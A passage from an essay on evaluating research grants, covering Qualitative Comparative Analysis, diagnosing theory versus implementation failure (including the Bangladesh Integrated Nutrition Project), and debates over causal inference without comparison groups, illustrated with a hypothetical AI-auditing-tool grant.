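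Consistency is 1.2 ÷ 1.5, or 0.8, and coverage is 1.2 ÷ 1.7, or 0.71. If the evaluator rounded every score to yes or no, only grants A and B would have the combination and only A of those two would be a success, so consistency would fall to 0.5. Ingo Rohlfing (2020) traces such disagreements to the formula, which weights cases differently when scores are rounded. An evaluator could therefore pass or fail the same combination depending on how she scored it.

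### How one grant can change the answer

If one of the three EUO grants had failed, the row's success rate would drop to 2/3, below the threshold of 0.8, and only EUo and eUO would pass. These two rows differ in two conditions, so they can't be combined. The solution would be "EUo or eUO", which would cover four of the six remaining successes.

The data do not support a literal reading of this result, which would imply that experienced researchers should keep their code secret and that researchers who publish their code should be new to the subject. Two of the three grants with all three conditions succeeded, but the solution excludes them because their row missed the threshold. With a threshold of 0.65, the solution would again be "EU or UO", and each combination would have a consistency of 0.8.

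Users of QCA call a row with both successes and failures *contradictory*. TASO's briefing *Qualitative Comparative Analysis* reproduces an example about the survival of European democracies between the world wars. Belgium, the Netherlands, Britain and Germany all scored yes for wealth, urbanization, literacy and industrial labor, but democracy collapsed only in Germany. TASO advises evaluators to use their knowledge of the cases to resolve the contradiction, for example by adding a condition. The evaluator might learn that the named user on the failed grant left her job in month 5, and add "the user stayed" as a fourth condition.

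Each new condition doubles the number of rows, because *k* yes-or-no conditions have 2^*k* possible combinations. Three conditions make 8 rows, four make 16 and ten make 1,024. With ten conditions, the 12 grants would leave at least 1,012 rows empty.

An empty row matters when its neighbors succeeded. The row euo makes no difference to the solution, because all three rows that differ from it in one condition contain only failures. But suppose the funder had never made the eUo grant. Every grant with a named user would then have succeeded, and the solution would depend on how the evaluator treated the missing combination:

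- The *conservative* solution, also called the complex solution, assumes nothing about empty rows and remains "EU or UO".
- The *parsimonious* solution counts an empty row as a success whenever this makes the answer simpler. Here the answer becomes just "U".
- The *intermediate* solution does so only where the evaluator's theory makes success plausible. If she expects earlier work and open outputs to help, she can't assume success without both, and the answer is again "EU or UO".

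### Twenty climate research projects

In *Shedding light on causal recipes for development research uptake*, Scholz, Kirbyshire and Simister (2016) applied QCA to research commissioned by the Climate and Development Knowledge Network, which the British and Dutch governments fund to help developing countries plan for climate change. They asked which combinations of conditions led officials and other intended users to take up the research within two years of its completion. They had complete data for only 20 of about 50 finished projects, and 10 of the 20 had led to uptake.

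The team began with 13 conditions, scored each on a four-point scale, and converted the scores to yes or no. A second researcher checked the coding. The team reported three paths, each with a consistency of 1, which together covered all ten successes.

| Path | Successes covered |
|---|---|
| Credible research, good communication, engaged users, prior demand, influence on public or expert debates | 8 |
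| Credible research, close contact with CDKN's other work, no policy-relevant gap in knowledge | 1 |
| Credible research, good communication, a policy-relevant gap in knowledge, little influence on debates | 1 |

One project on the first path studied deadly heat waves in Ahmedabad, India. The city government was a partner in the project, adopted a heat action plan and set aside $100,000 for its first phase. The team was surprised that earlier relationships between researchers and policymakers did not appear in any path. In Ahmedabad, such a relationship had helped create the demand, but it was not enough by itself to produce uptake.

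The first path probably includes more conditions than it needs. According to the parsimonious solution in the annex, the same eight successes had both prior demand and good communication, and no project with both failed. The data therefore don't show that engagement and influence on debates added anything. Influence on debates is also an early result of research rather than a cause the funder could put in place. After the first results, the team decided its cutoff for engagement was too low and counted only the top score as a yes. That score required users to ask for the outputs after the project had ended, which overlaps with uptake.

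The cutoff for uptake was much lower. A project counted as a success if a policy change was still possible and people were using the research to work toward it. A heat plan with a budget therefore counted the same as research that had not yet changed any policy.

The team also dropped two conditions, political stability and a receptive political environment, because they "behaved contrary to logic". Uptake had occurred in 3 of the 10 projects scored as stable and in 7 of the other 10. This pattern may be due to the small sample or unsuitable country scores, but the team should have examined the cases rather than dropping the condition because the result was surprising. The remaining 11 conditions allow 2,048 combinations, and 20 projects can cover at most 20 of them, or about 1 percent. The team then reduced the list further.

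Scholz and colleagues called credible research a necessary condition because all ten successes had it. But 17 of the 20 projects had it, including seven failures, and a condition that nearly every case meets can easily appear necessary. Even if credibility had nothing to do with uptake, there would be an 11 percent chance that the three projects without it were all among the ten failures. By the same calculation, the chance that all seven successes in the invented portfolio would have a named user is only 1 percent.

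These criticisms are possible because Scholz and colleagues published their scoring scales and all three types of solution. They presented the results as questions for further study. Befani's *Multiple Pathways to Policy Impact* also tested research uptake, using 40 cases to examine whether civil society organizations had used research in their campaigns. Befani compared a form of QCA with a statistical analysis and found a limited number of moderately complex routes to uptake.

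### Repeating the analysis on Polish subsidies

An evaluator can also run QCA several times, using each result to improve the next analysis. *The potential of consecutive qualitative comparative analysis as a systematic strategy* (Krupnik, Szczucka et al., 2023) applies this approach to two Polish programs that subsidized companies' research and development. A company counted as successful if it had earned income from the innovation it developed with the subsidy.

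The first model covered 36 cases and confirmed the evaluators' expectation, based on earlier research, that companies would succeed if they were larger than microenterprises and had experience with new products. Its consistency was 0.75 and its coverage 0.83. The evaluators then learned from interviews that they had measured income much too early for many companies, and that some inexperienced microenterprises had also succeeded.

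For the second model, the evaluators used administrative data on 89 cases from the other program. They found seven combinations with a consistency of 0.90, but these covered only 49 percent of successes, partly because they left out any combination found in just one company. They also couldn't explain why some conditions mattered. For example, having a subcontractor seemed important, but they couldn't tell from the data what the subcontractor had contributed.

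The third model included only the 34 companies that agreed to an interview. The evaluators merged related conditions into five broader ones and added a sixth, the absence of radical changes in the market. They again found seven combinations, with a consistency of 0.96 and a coverage of 1. Many inexperienced companies had succeeded by working formally with universities or other partners, and this also explained the role of the subcontractors. The finding is useful because a funder can help a new company find a partner, even though it can't give the company experience.

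The better scores are weaker evidence of progress than they seem. Six conditions allow 64 combinations, and seven routes can fit 34 companies quite closely even if some of the routes arose by chance. Krupnik and colleagues acknowledge that many other models would also have scored satisfactorily, and they used theory and their knowledge of the companies to choose among them. An independent test would apply the final model to companies that were not used to build it.

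### Criticisms and replies

Lucas and Szatrowski, the harshest critics of QCA, tested it on simulated data in *Qualitative Comparative Analysis in Critical Perspective* (2014) and called it "a nonanalytic means to identify asymmetric causal illusions". Their paper drew several replies, and Rohlfing mentions a "notorious mistake" in their first simulation. Olsen replied in *The Usefulness of QCA Under Realist Assumptions* (2014) that they had misunderstood what QCA users mean by necessary and sufficient causes. She also argued that QCA can show several routes to the same outcome. This is an advantage over a single average effect only if the routes are genuine.

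Krogslund, Choi and Poertner (2014), in *Fuzzy Sets on Shaky Ground*, reanalyzed three published political science studies. They found that small changes in the thresholds and scoring produced very different and often contradictory solutions, and that QCA was very likely to include randomly generated variables in its solutions. According to a review by Tatarczyk, the political scientist Bear Braumoeller also complained in 2015 that QCA is highly prone to false positives.

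The invented portfolio shows how a random variable can enter the solution. After one EUO grant fails, that row contains two successes and a failure. Suppose the evaluator tosses a coin for every grant and adds the result as a fourth condition. There is a one in four chance that the coin lands one way for the failed grant and the other way for both successful grants. The coin would then resolve the contradiction and appear in the solution. If she tried four irrelevant conditions like this in turn, the chance that at least one would do so is 68 percent.

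Prominent supporters of QCA replied that simulations with artificial data are unsuitable for judging the method. A researcher who knows her cases would never use a coin toss as a condition, but she might try several plausible but irrelevant conditions, and the algebra would process them in the same way as the coin toss.

In *Often Trusted But Never (Properly) Tested*, Baumgartner and Thiem reject both positions. They argue that a data-driven test of whether a method finds the right causes requires artificial data, and that all the earlier simulations were flawed. In their own trials, only the parsimonious solution was correct, so they advise researchers to stop using the conservative and intermediate solutions for causal claims.

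The portfolio has no eUo grant, and every grant with a named user succeeded, so nothing in the data shows that earlier work or open outputs made a difference to those grants. Baumgartner and Thiem are right that a solution of "EU or UO" would imply a difference that nobody had observed. But a funder could misread the shorter solution, "U", which means that only the named user has been shown to matter. It is weak evidence that a newcomer with a named user and secret code will succeed, since the funder has never tried that combination. Following Baumgartner and Thiem's advice for the CDKN projects would mean choosing the shorter recipe of demand and communication.

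### Checking whether a solution is robust

Krogslund and colleagues recommend that researchers first show the results for all possible thresholds, and only then use their knowledge of the cases to defend their choice. They also recommend changing the scoring and the list of conditions to see whether the solution still holds. Thomann, Ege and Paustyan (2022) warn that applications of QCA too often fall short of recommended practice, so a funder should ask for these checks in the contract.

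In the invented portfolio, the evaluator might report the following:

| Change | Solution | Is U in every success? |
|---|---|---|
| None | EU or UO | Yes |
| One EUO grant fails; threshold 0.8 | EUo or eUO | Yes |
| One EUO grant fails; threshold 0.65 | EU or UO | Yes |
| The eUo grant succeeds | U | Yes |
| No eUo grant; conservative solution | EU or UO | Yes |
| No eUo grant; parsimonious solution | U | Yes |

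The finding about named users holds under every change, but the findings about earlier work and open outputs depend on one or two grants. The funder could reasonably start asking applicants to name a user, but it shouldn't yet reject newcomers or require everyone to publish their code.

The evaluator can further check the solution by randomly shuffling the outcomes among the grants many times and counting how often she gets a solution that fits as well as the real one. She can also use process tracing on a typical success and on the failed EUO grant to find out whether the named user influenced what happened.

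### What an alignment portfolio would need

A funder needs the same information about every grant, since QCA can't handle missing values. An evaluator would have to leave out the six grants about which Sempere found very little, or ask the grantees for more information. The grants left out may differ from the rest, as in the CDKN study, where most of the projects with enough data were early ones.

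The grants should also be similar enough to judge by the same outcome. A fund that has paid for auditing tools, theoretical papers and training courses can't sensibly score them all on whether a developer used the result. Four conditions give 16 possible combinations, so 30 completed grants for tools would be a reasonable start. Smaller funders could pool their records, but they would first have to agree on definitions, because one funder might count a friendly acquaintance as a "named user" and another might not.

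The funder can start keeping the necessary records when it makes the grant:

| What to score | When to record it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier work | At application | Papers or software from before the grant |
| Named user | By month 3 | A dated message in which the user agrees to take part and says what she needs |
| Open outputs | On the day of release | Public code and data |
| Use by a developer | 12 and 24 months after the grant ends | The developer's confirmation that it ran the tool on an unreleased model |

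Dates show whether a condition came before the outcome. If researchers publish their code only after a developer adopts the tool, open outputs can't have caused the adoption. Two people should score the conditions without knowing which grants succeeded. The funder should keep the original four-point or written scores in case it later wants to move a cutoff.

Alignment grants may not be independent cases, because only a few companies develop frontier models. If one developer decides to try every outside tool it can find, five grants could count as successes in the same month for a reason that isn't in the truth table. The evaluator should record which developer used each tool, then repeat the analysis leaving out one developer at a time.

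## Telling a wrong theory from poor execution

When a program disappoints, either its theory was wrong or the program wasn't carried out well enough to test it. Edward Suchman and Carol Weiss drew this distinction early in the history of evaluation. In *implementation failure*, the program never starts the process that should produce the result. In *theory failure*, the program starts that process, but the result doesn't follow. A funder who confuses the two may abandon a sound idea that was badly managed, or replace the manager when the real problem is the theory.

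Confusing a wrong theory with poor execution matters because disappointing results are common. According to Vital City, a New York policy publication, Isabel Sawhill reviewed ten randomized trials of large federal social programs and found that nine showed weak or no positive effects. Peter Rossi had pointed out that such results might come from poor delivery of sound programs.

Sources differ on where to draw the line between a wrong theory and poor execution. Funnell and Rogers (2011), in *Purposeful Program Theory*, imagine a program that gives people apples to improve their health. If the apples never arrive, the implementation has failed. If they arrive and nobody eats them, Funnell and Rogers blame the theory of how to change people's behavior. But *Essence of Program Theory*, which uses the same example, counts uneaten apples as a possible implementation failure. A workable rule is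 to count what the program's staff had to do as execution, and what they expected other people to do in response as theory. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat makes a similar division between how a program should operate and the behavior it should trigger.

A program can also look like a failure when it isn't one. The evaluator may have measured the wrong thing or too few people to detect a real effect, or the effect may need more time to appear. Conversely, *Carol Weiss and Program Theory*, an online essay, describes a program that gets good results even though the mechanisms its designers relied on never operated.

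### The order of diagnosis

The evaluator works along the causal chain from the beginning:

1. Find the first link whose expected effect did not appear, or was much smaller than the next link needed.
2. Check whether staff delivered the program as the theory required up to that point, to the right people and in the right amount and quality.
3. Check whether the measurement could have detected the effect, and whether the effect had time to appear.
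4. Judge the theory only if the delivery, the measurement and the timing were adequate. Otherwise the theory is untested.

When one link in a program's theory breaks, that failure isn't evidence against the links after it. Weiss noted in her article for the Global Family Research Project that evaluators need not wait for data on long-term outcomes once the process has broken down. If the link broke for most people but not all, evaluators can still learn about later links from the people for whom it held, though they may be unusual.

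### The Bangladesh Integrated Nutrition Project

In the early 1990s, 64 percent of children under five in Bangladesh were stunted, or too short for their age. From 1995 to 2002, the government ran a nutrition project modeled on a much-praised one in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu. It cost about $66 million, mostly World Bank money. In each community, a local mother with at least eight years of schooling worked as a nutrition promoter. She weighed children under two every month, advised mothers, and gave extra food to malnourished or slow-growing children and to malnourished pregnant women.

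Counseling was the core of the project because its planners believed bad habits caused at least as much malnutrition as poverty did. Many women, for example, ate less during pregnancy so that a smaller baby would be easier to deliver. Ten years earlier, a World Bank study had concluded nearly the opposite, that malnutrition in Bangladesh was essentially a problem of poverty and rural employment.

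*Maintaining Momentum to 2015?*, an impact study by the World Bank's evaluation department, reconstructs two causal chains. For counseling to work, the project had to reach the people who made decisions about food, and they had to take part, learn the advice and follow it. For feeding to work, promoters had to select the right children and women, who had to eat the food on top of their usual meals. The findings below come from that study and the World Bank's *Project Performance Assessment Report Bangladesh Integrated Nutrition Project* (2005). The diagnoses apply the rule about staff and other people.

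| Link | What happened | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Mothers bring their children | Promoters regularly weighed 88% of children | Held |
| Advice reaches the people who decide | Promoters counseled mothers but seldom husbands or mothers-in-law | Theory |
| Promoters counsel the mothers | Over a third of mothers whose children received food reported no counseling | Execution |
| Mothers learn the advice | Knowledge rose | Held |
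| Mothers follow it | 94% knew to avoid hard work in pregnancy; 53% did so | Mostly theory |
| The right children receive food | About 70% of eligible children got none | Mostly execution |
| The food is extra | 32% of women shared theirs | Both |
| Food in pregnancy raises birth weight | Women gained less than 1 kg more than in comparison areas | Mostly theory |

Only one woman in five made decisions about her own and her children's health by herself, and only one in ten of those living with their mothers-in-law did. Men did the shopping. The planning document mentioned mothers 35 times, but husbands and mothers-in-law only once each. The project held meetings for married couples, but the evaluators found only wives there. The evaluators call a step that the design ignored a *missing link*, and a step that staff attempted without much success a *weak link*. A missing link is a fault in the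 theory, while a weak link needs further investigation.

The gap between knowledge and practice is the clearest evidence against the theory, because the women had heard the advice and agreed with it. Full participation raised a woman's chance of knowing a given piece of advice by 10 to 23 percent, but the gap was about as wide in the project areas as in the comparison areas, so the project spread good habits only as far as it spread knowledge. White (2009), in *Theory-Based Impact Evaluation*, recalls a focus group in which women said they might follow the advice once their mothers-in-law were dead. Women with farm work or small children couldn't rest, and poor women couldn't eat more.

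The feeding failed at an earlier step, mainly because promoters chose the wrong children. The evaluators showed ten promoters four growth charts, and none recognized the chart of a child who was growing normally. The admission rules also let in slow-growing children who were well nourished. In one set of records, over 40 percent of the enrolled children were not malnourished. Yet severely malnourished children who received food did gain weight, so the theory behind the feeding held for the children who needed it most.

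Better execution would probably have achieved less for pregnant women, because a woman's weight before pregnancy affects her baby's birth weight more than the weight she gains during it. Malnourished and destitute women did benefit noticeably from the project, however.

By the end of the project, moderate malnutrition was 1.2 percentage points lower in project areas than in matched areas, and severe malnutrition was 0.2 points lower. The project had aimed to cut moderate malnutrition by 25 percent and severe malnutrition by 40 percent. The World Bank's evaluators called the improvement significant but very small, while White, who led the evaluation, later wrote that there was no impact overall. The project's own monitoring had shown large falls in severe malnutrition, but malnutrition was falling across the country as rice harvests grew and rice became cheaper.

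The evaluation may have missed some benefits. Nobody measured anemia or disorders caused by a lack of vitamin A or iodine, although the project had targets for all of them. In project areas, 65 percent of mothers took vitamin A after giving birth, compared with 13 percent in the comparison areas. White also suggests that the counseling may at first have caused quarrels with husbands and mothers-in-law, and that a later evaluation might find a benefit. The figures give little support to the idea of a delayed benefit, because the difference in moderate malnutrition shrank from 2.5 points at midterm to 1.2 at the end, though changes of survey company make the two hard to compare.

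The evaluators gave more than one diagnosis. In one place they take the contrast with Tamil Nadu as a sign of weak implementation, and in another they add that mothers lacked resources. White and Masset (2007), in *Assessing interventions to improve child nutrition*, fault both the counseling and the feeding for unsuitable targeting and for failing to reach the intended groups. The table supports the view that the counseling rested on a wrong idea of what stopped mothers from feeding their children better, and that the feeding was carried out too poorly to test the theory behind it.

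Brown (2020), in *2020 Rossi Award Lecture*, reports that Rossi gave three reasons why most programs fail: the wrong question, the wrong intervention and poor implementation. The planners in Bangladesh may have asked the wrong question by focusing on ignorance. The evaluators estimated that giving rice to families with children would have cost half as much per life saved. *Admissible Evidence in the Court of Development Evaluation* reports that another Bangladeshi project, which started from people's livelihoods and rights, reduced stunting by 4.5 percentage points a year. The two projects are not directly comparable, but that reduction would be surprising if bad habits were the main obstacle.

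The diagnosis came after the World Bank had already decided, in 1998, to expand the project nationwide based on the monitoring data. The successor project revised the rules for feeding children but kept the basic model. According to White, it was in trouble within three years and closed early, and its managers shelved the planned impact study because implementation was so weak that the lack of impact was obvious.

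### When the program is research

A research grant depends on a scientific hypothesis and a theory of change, which explains who will use the answer, and either can fail without the other. Suppose a grant funds an auditing tool that assumes hidden objectives that arise by accident resemble planted ones, and a careful team shows that they don't. The hypothesis has failed, but the grant has succeeded if other groups stop building tools on that assumption. For this to happen, the test must have been able to detect a resemblance if there was one, and the team must publish the result. Researchers judging sparse autoencoders, a technique for interpreting a language model's internal activity, also have to tell a wrong theory from poor execution.

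Researchers usually know much better than their funder why a project failed, and they have a reason to give the explanation that reflects better on them. A team that wasted its first year can say that the idea was hard. The evaluator should then ask whether the team reproduced known results before trying anything new, how many of the planned experiments it ran, and what took up the rest of the time.

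A team whose idea has failed can say that it needed more money. The evaluator should check how the results changed as spending rose. If a tool found three of ten planted objectives whether the team spent $5,000, $10,000 or $20,000 on computing, another $20,000 probably won't help. If it found one, then three, then five, the team's claim is more credible. Flat results don't prove that the idea is wrong, because some methods begin to work only at a large scale, but a team that relies on this argument should say in advance at what scale it expects results to improve.

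### A failed trial on a frontier model

Suppose the tool in the invented grant finds six of ten objectives that an outsider planted in small test models. A developer then lends the researchers three versions of a frontier model, each with a hidden objective that arose by accident and that the developer's staff have already found. The tool finds none of the three. The researchers blame a lack of time, because they had only two days with each version, enough for a fifth of their usual search. A critic concludes that accidental objectives differ from planted ones.

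The trial may have included too few model versions. If the tool worked as well on these three as on the test models, it would miss all of them only 6 percent of the time (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4). A tool that found 30 percent of hidden objectives might still be useful to auditors, but it would miss all three 34 percent of the time. The trial was *underpowered*, meaning too small to reliably detect a useful effect. With ten versions, such a tool would miss them all only 3 percent of the time.

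Testing more models would not help if each search was too short. The evaluator can check that excuse with little work by asking the researchers to repeat the search on ten test models in a fifth of the usual time. If the tool finds only one objective instead of six, the short search could explain the failure. If it still finds six, the excuse is much weaker, though a larger model may need a longer search.

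The best test uses planted and accidental objectives in the same frontier model, with a full search for each:

| Planted objectives | Accidental objectives | Likely diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Found | Found | The first search was too short |
| Found | Missed | Accidental objectives don't resemble planted ones |
| Missed | Missed | The tool doesn't work on models of this size |

Suppose the tool found six of ten planted objectives and none of ten accidental ones. If it were equally good at finding both kinds, a split this lopsided in favor of the planted ones would occur only about once in 200 trials. The theory would then have failed at the assumption behind link 2. If the tool missed both kinds, a different assumption would have failed, and the researchers might be able to redesign the tool.

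If the developer knows of only two or three accidental objectives, all of which its existing methods could find, the evaluator should report that the assumption is still untested. She should also look at any objective that the tool reported but the developer had not listed, because the researchers may have scored the tool's first real discovery as a false alarm.

### Manifund's review of its own grants

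Manifund is a funding platform that gives experts budgets of $50,000 to $400,000 to distribute to projects they choose. In 2025 it published *What makes a good "regrant"?*, Richardson's review of six AI safety grants made this way. Richardson praises three and argues that the other three suited the scheme less well.

Richardson comes closest to judging the hypothesis separately from the grant when he discusses the $143,200 given to the team that became Timaeus. The money paid for early work on developmental interpretability, which studies how abrupt changes during training shape a neural network's internal structure. His measure of success was whether the team found out if the agenda was worth pursuing, so a well-supported negative answer would also have counted as success. He believes the answer was yes. But he admits he isn't well placed to judge the agenda, and he doesn't describe what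 a negative answer would have looked like. Part of his evidence is papers and talks, which a team can also produce while pursuing a mistaken agenda.

Another grant shows how a change of plan can look like poor execution. Two of Manifund's experts gave $9,000 toward the 2024 edition of the Shallow Review. The most expensive version of the plan included a polished report for policymakers. The report never appeared, so nobody yet knows whether policymakers would have read it. Leech explains in *Shallow review of AI safety 2024* that the team dropped it after comments from funders and kept the surplus for the next edition.

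Richardson's objections to the other three grants are mostly about the scheme. For instance, one expert gave $250,000 to a project of the organization he runs. Richardson also raises a doubt about theory, that a $200,000 benchmark might help developers make AI more capable. Another doubt is about execution, that SaferAI's leaders were inexperienced for an organization growing so fast. Both are predictions, and the review came too early to check them. The review includes no project that clearly failed to meet its own goals, so readers can't tell how Manifund would diagnose such a failure. Sempere's ratings of Long-Term Future Fund grants are similarly unclear, because "not successful" could mean a wrong theory or poor execution.

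Richardson commends the section of SaferAI's proposal on the most likely causes of failure. A funder could ask every applicant for such a section and later compare it with what went wrong.

### What each diagnosis means for renewal

If the execution failed, the funder still doesn't know whether the idea works. For the auditing tool, the funder could pay for a longer trial and postpone its decision on the other $600,000. If the researchers caused the delay and can't explain what they would change, the funder could offer the idea to another team.

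If the theory failed a fair test, the funder should stop funding work on it but pay to publish the result. The funder should not hold the result against the researchers, who have shown that they can run a decisive test. A funder that punishes every negative result will encourage grantees to run tests too weak to produce one.

If the measurement was faulty, the funder needs better measurements of what the program has already done, which usually cost less than another round of the program. If the effect needs more time, the funder can often wait without renewing. For example, if no developer has released a model since the tool was ready, it means very little that no audit team has used the tool on a new model. As with a verdict of "repair first", the funder should set a date for looking again and name an early sign that it expects by then, such as an audit team installing the tool.

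A program with several parts may need a separate decision for each. In Bangladesh, the evidence supported continuing to feed malnourished children, with simpler admission rules and promoters who could read the charts. It did not support expanding the same counseling to more villages, however well the promoters delivered it. Someone first needed to try counseling husbands and mothers-in-law too, and to find out what the poorest mothers could afford to change.

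## Whether the causal claims hold without a comparison group

The Bangladesh nutrition project looked successful in its own monitoring data, and only a comparison with similar areas showed how little it had achieved. Alignment funders rarely have such a comparison, and evaluators disagree about how far theory-based methods can support causal claims without one.

### Cook's case for experiments

In *The false choice between theory-based evaluation and experimentation* (2000), the methodologist Thomas Cook accepts theory-based evaluation for planning programs and as a supplement to experiments, but not as a replacement for them. The main difficulty is that confirming every step in a theory doesn't show that the program caused those steps. For example, a trainee may attend a course, become punctual and find a job, but if employers were hiring almost anyone that year, the trainee might have found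 a job without the course.

Cook explains in *Randomized Experiments in Education* (2002) that random assignment deals with this problem directly by making the program and control groups alike on average at the start. He describes an American law that cited one school reform program as proven effective. The evidence consisted of testimony, simple studies by the program's own staff, and one study of test results over time. A court had ordered the schools in that last study to adopt the program and cut class sizes by about 40 percent at the same time. A careful evaluator would have listed smaller classes as a rival explanation but would have struggled to separate the two effects by interviewing teachers.

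Cook also cites research that compared experiments with other designs on the same questions. The other designs often gave different answers, and their results varied more even when the averages agreed. This is only indirect evidence against theory-based evaluation, because those studies mostly tested statistical substitutes for random assignment. In a direct test, evaluators would carry out a contribution analysis of a program that also had a randomized trial, without seeing the trial's results. A series of such tests would show how often contribution claims are right.

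Many evaluators reply that experiments are impractical. Bell and Peck examined 15 common concerns about randomized experiments and concluded that none rules out using them much more widely for social programs. Cook accepts another criticism, that an experiment can measure an effect without explaining it. He wants experimenters to measure the intermediate steps in both the treatment and control groups and to send observers into both. Such an experiment would test a theory of change and provide the comparison that a theory-based evaluation lacks.

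### Mechanisms and supporting conditions

Pawson and Tilley think that a difference between two groups is only a pattern, and that an evaluator knows the cause when she knows the mechanism behind it. In one of their examples, a spark makes gunpowder explode because of the powder's chemical composition, and only if the powder is dry enough. Somebody who averaged the results of many sparks on wet and dry powder would learn little about either.

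*Addressing attribution of cause and effect in small n impact evaluations* (White and Phillips, 2012) describes a realist evaluation of a hospital in Ho, Ghana, led by Bruno Marchal. His team investigated whether a set of management practices had improved the hospital's performance. They used interviews, observations and health records to distinguish what the managers wanted, what they said they had achieved and what they actually did. The findings supported much of the original theory and added some factors that had improved the working climate. They help explain how the practices affected the staff, but evidence about the mechanism in one hospital can't show how much better the hospital performed than it would have under ordinary management.

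The philosopher Nancy Cartwright raises a different problem, that an experiment's results may not apply elsewhere. According to DFID's *Broadening the Range of Designs and Methods for Impact Evaluations* (2012), a study led by Elliot Stern, she distinguishes between what worked in one place, what works generally and what will work in a particular place. A trial establishes only the first. To predict whether a program will work in a new place, a policymaker also has to know which "helping factors" it needed and whether they are present there.

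Cook's own account of class sizes shows why this matters. After a randomized experiment in Tennessee found benefits from smaller classes, California cut its class sizes too. It needed so many more teachers that it hired people with little training and no experience, and it had to put some classes in unsuitable buildings. The Tennessee schools had not faced a shortage on that scale.

Cartwright's argument shows a limit on what a trial can prove, but it isn't a reason to prefer the alternatives. A process-tracing study of one AI developer has the same limit, because another developer may have different managers and no regulator. Realists would at least investigate those conditions, and so would evaluators running Cook's better experiments.

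### Eliminating rival causes

Michael Scriven, a philosopher and evaluator, thought evaluators needed little program theory to identify a cause. In his *General Elimination Methodology*, the evaluator lists every plausible cause of an outcome and works out what traces each would have left (its *modus operandi*, as in a criminal investigation). The evaluator then examines the facts and rejects any cause whose traces are missing.

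White and Phillips give the example of an advocacy campaign that tried to influence a US Supreme Court decision. The evaluators considered two rival possibilities: that the Court ignored outside influences, and that other outside influences mattered more than the campaign. They compared campaign documents, legal briefs, court records and press reports, and interviewed people who knew the case.

Elimination works well when the list of possible causes is complete and each cause leaves distinctive traces. A doctor can often meet both conditions because earlier research has established what each disease does to the body. An evaluator of AI policy has no comparable research to draw on, so she may leave the true cause off the list, and several causes may leave the same trace, such as a meeting between managers and outside experts. The method therefore needs more theory than Scriven's view suggests,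 because someone has to know what traces each cause would leave.

Correctly ruling out other causes of an outcome also doesn't show what would have happened without the program. A detective may prove that one man fired the fatal shot without checking whether a second gunman was waiting to kill the victim if the first failed.

### Matching the design to the question

DFID's study takes a middle position, arguing that no design is best for every purpose and that evaluators should start from the question they need to answer. The last column of the table below applies this advice to the invented grant.

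| Question | Designs that suit it | Use on the invented grant |
|---|---|---|
| How much of the result did the program cause? | Experiments and statistical studies | Compare audits with and without the tool |
| Did the program make a difference? | Experiments, contribution analysis, QCA | Test whether the tool was among the developer's reasons |
| How did it make a difference? | Theory-based evaluation, especially realist | Find out why one audit team kept the tool and another dropped it |
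| Will it work elsewhere? | Participatory studies, natural experiments, syntheses of several studies | Compare developers with different rules on outside software |

The study's conditions for an experiment are similar to those in the UK government's guidance, but they also require one main cause and one main effect. DFID had found that only a small proportion of its programs suited the mainly experimental and statistical methods in use.

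White and Phillips favor an experiment or a similar design when the program could be assigned to many units. According to GSDRC's summary of an earlier paper, White thought randomized trials were often the most effective way to deal with *selection bias*, which arises when the people who join a program differ from those who don't. When there are only one or a few units, as when a campaign tries to change a national policy, White and Phillips recommend setting out a theory and its rivals, then gathering evidence on each.

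Designs with a comparison group and theory-based evaluations both rely on counterfactuals, although TASO's *How do small n impact evaluations work?* describes methods for small numbers of cases as drawing on a different understanding of causation. White and Phillips acknowledge that an explanation by mechanisms includes implicit counterfactuals, because the evaluator has to show that the traces of other causes are absent. In process tracing, she has to estimate how likely a document would be if the program had made no difference. Cook wants to observe a close substitute for the counterfactual, while theory-based evaluators infer it from what they know about the case. Carter reports that Funnell and Rogers include counterfactual comparison as a step in theory-based evaluation.

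DFID's study also blurs the distinction between whether a program contributed to a result and whether the result would have happened without it. It lists "Would these impacts have happened anyhow?" under the question of whether a program made a difference, and recommends contribution analysis for it. Yet it uses Mayne's idea of causal packages, under which a program can contribute to a result that would have happened anyway. It also suggests that decision makers may not need to know what would have happened otherwise. A government that is one of many partners in an aid program might be satisfied to know that it contributed, but a funder choosing between two grants should also want to know what would happen without each grant.

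### How large an effect a single case can show

White and Phillips claim that small-number methods can show a contribution, and that an evaluator who has reconstructed the causal chain can also place the effect on a rough scale, from no discernible impact to high impact. She can't give an exact figure. This is reasonable when the evidence is strong, but the same paper gives good reasons to distrust the scale when it depends on what people say.

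One reason is *courtesy bias*, the tendency to tell interviewers what they seem to want to hear. In Madagascar, patients interviewed as they left a clinic said they were more satisfied with their treatment than people in household surveys in the same areas. In Ghana, users of a new cooking stove reported better health, although the stove had not reduced their exposure to harmful fumes. The training had emphasized health benefits, so users may have repeated what they thought interviewers wanted to hear, but a placebo effect might also explain the reports.

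People also tend to credit individuals for changes caused by wider circumstances. On a World Bank blog, White wrote that this leads them to overstate the role of programs. He accused the bank of a related bias in its reviews of loans for economic reform, saying it credited the reforms when a country's economy did well and blamed the government for carrying them out poorly when the economy did badly.

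If an evaluator asked the auditing tool's researchers, its funder and the head of the audit team to rate its influence from 1 to 5, the three ratings would probably share a bias, so averaging them would not remove it.

### The dispute over realist trials

In 2012 Chris Bonell and colleagues proposed combining the two traditions in *realist randomized controlled trials* of public health programs. Researchers would randomly assign the program, measure the steps between the program and its outcomes, and use differences between places and groups to test theories about mechanisms and contexts. They could then learn how a program worked while still having the strongest evidence, from random assignment, that it worked.

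Marchal and colleagues replied in 2013 that a realist trial was an oxymoron. They argued that randomized trials rest on assumptions about causation that realists reject, and that the proposal did not account for central principles of realist evaluation. They preferred the name "theory-informed" trials. Bonell and colleagues answered that researchers, not methods, make assumptions.

This dispute is partly about a label, since Marchal and colleagues agreed that theory could improve trials. The more important disagreement is whether a trial can account for context. Suppose auditors find 30 percent of planted objectives without the tool and 60 percent with it. By the standard formula for comparing two proportions, a trial would need 84 audits, 42 in each group, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Testing whether the tool gives more help to auditors who know its makers than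 to those who don't would take roughly four times as many audits, even if the two effects differed by 30 percentage points. Testing a theory with several contexts would soon require more audits than anyone carries out.

How much this matters depends on how often context changes an effect. Cook recalls that educational researchers Lee Cronbach and Richard Snow looked for teaching methods that suited some students better than others, and found few cases that held up. Either such differences are rarer than many theorists think, or the available tests were too weak to find them. Cook also notes that policymakers can often ignore the difference between a large benefit and a small one, but must know if the program harms some people. The evaluator of an auditing tool should therefore check first whether any group of auditors finds fewer faults when using it than without it, perhaps because they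 trust its reports and stop looking.

### What the invented grant's evidence can show

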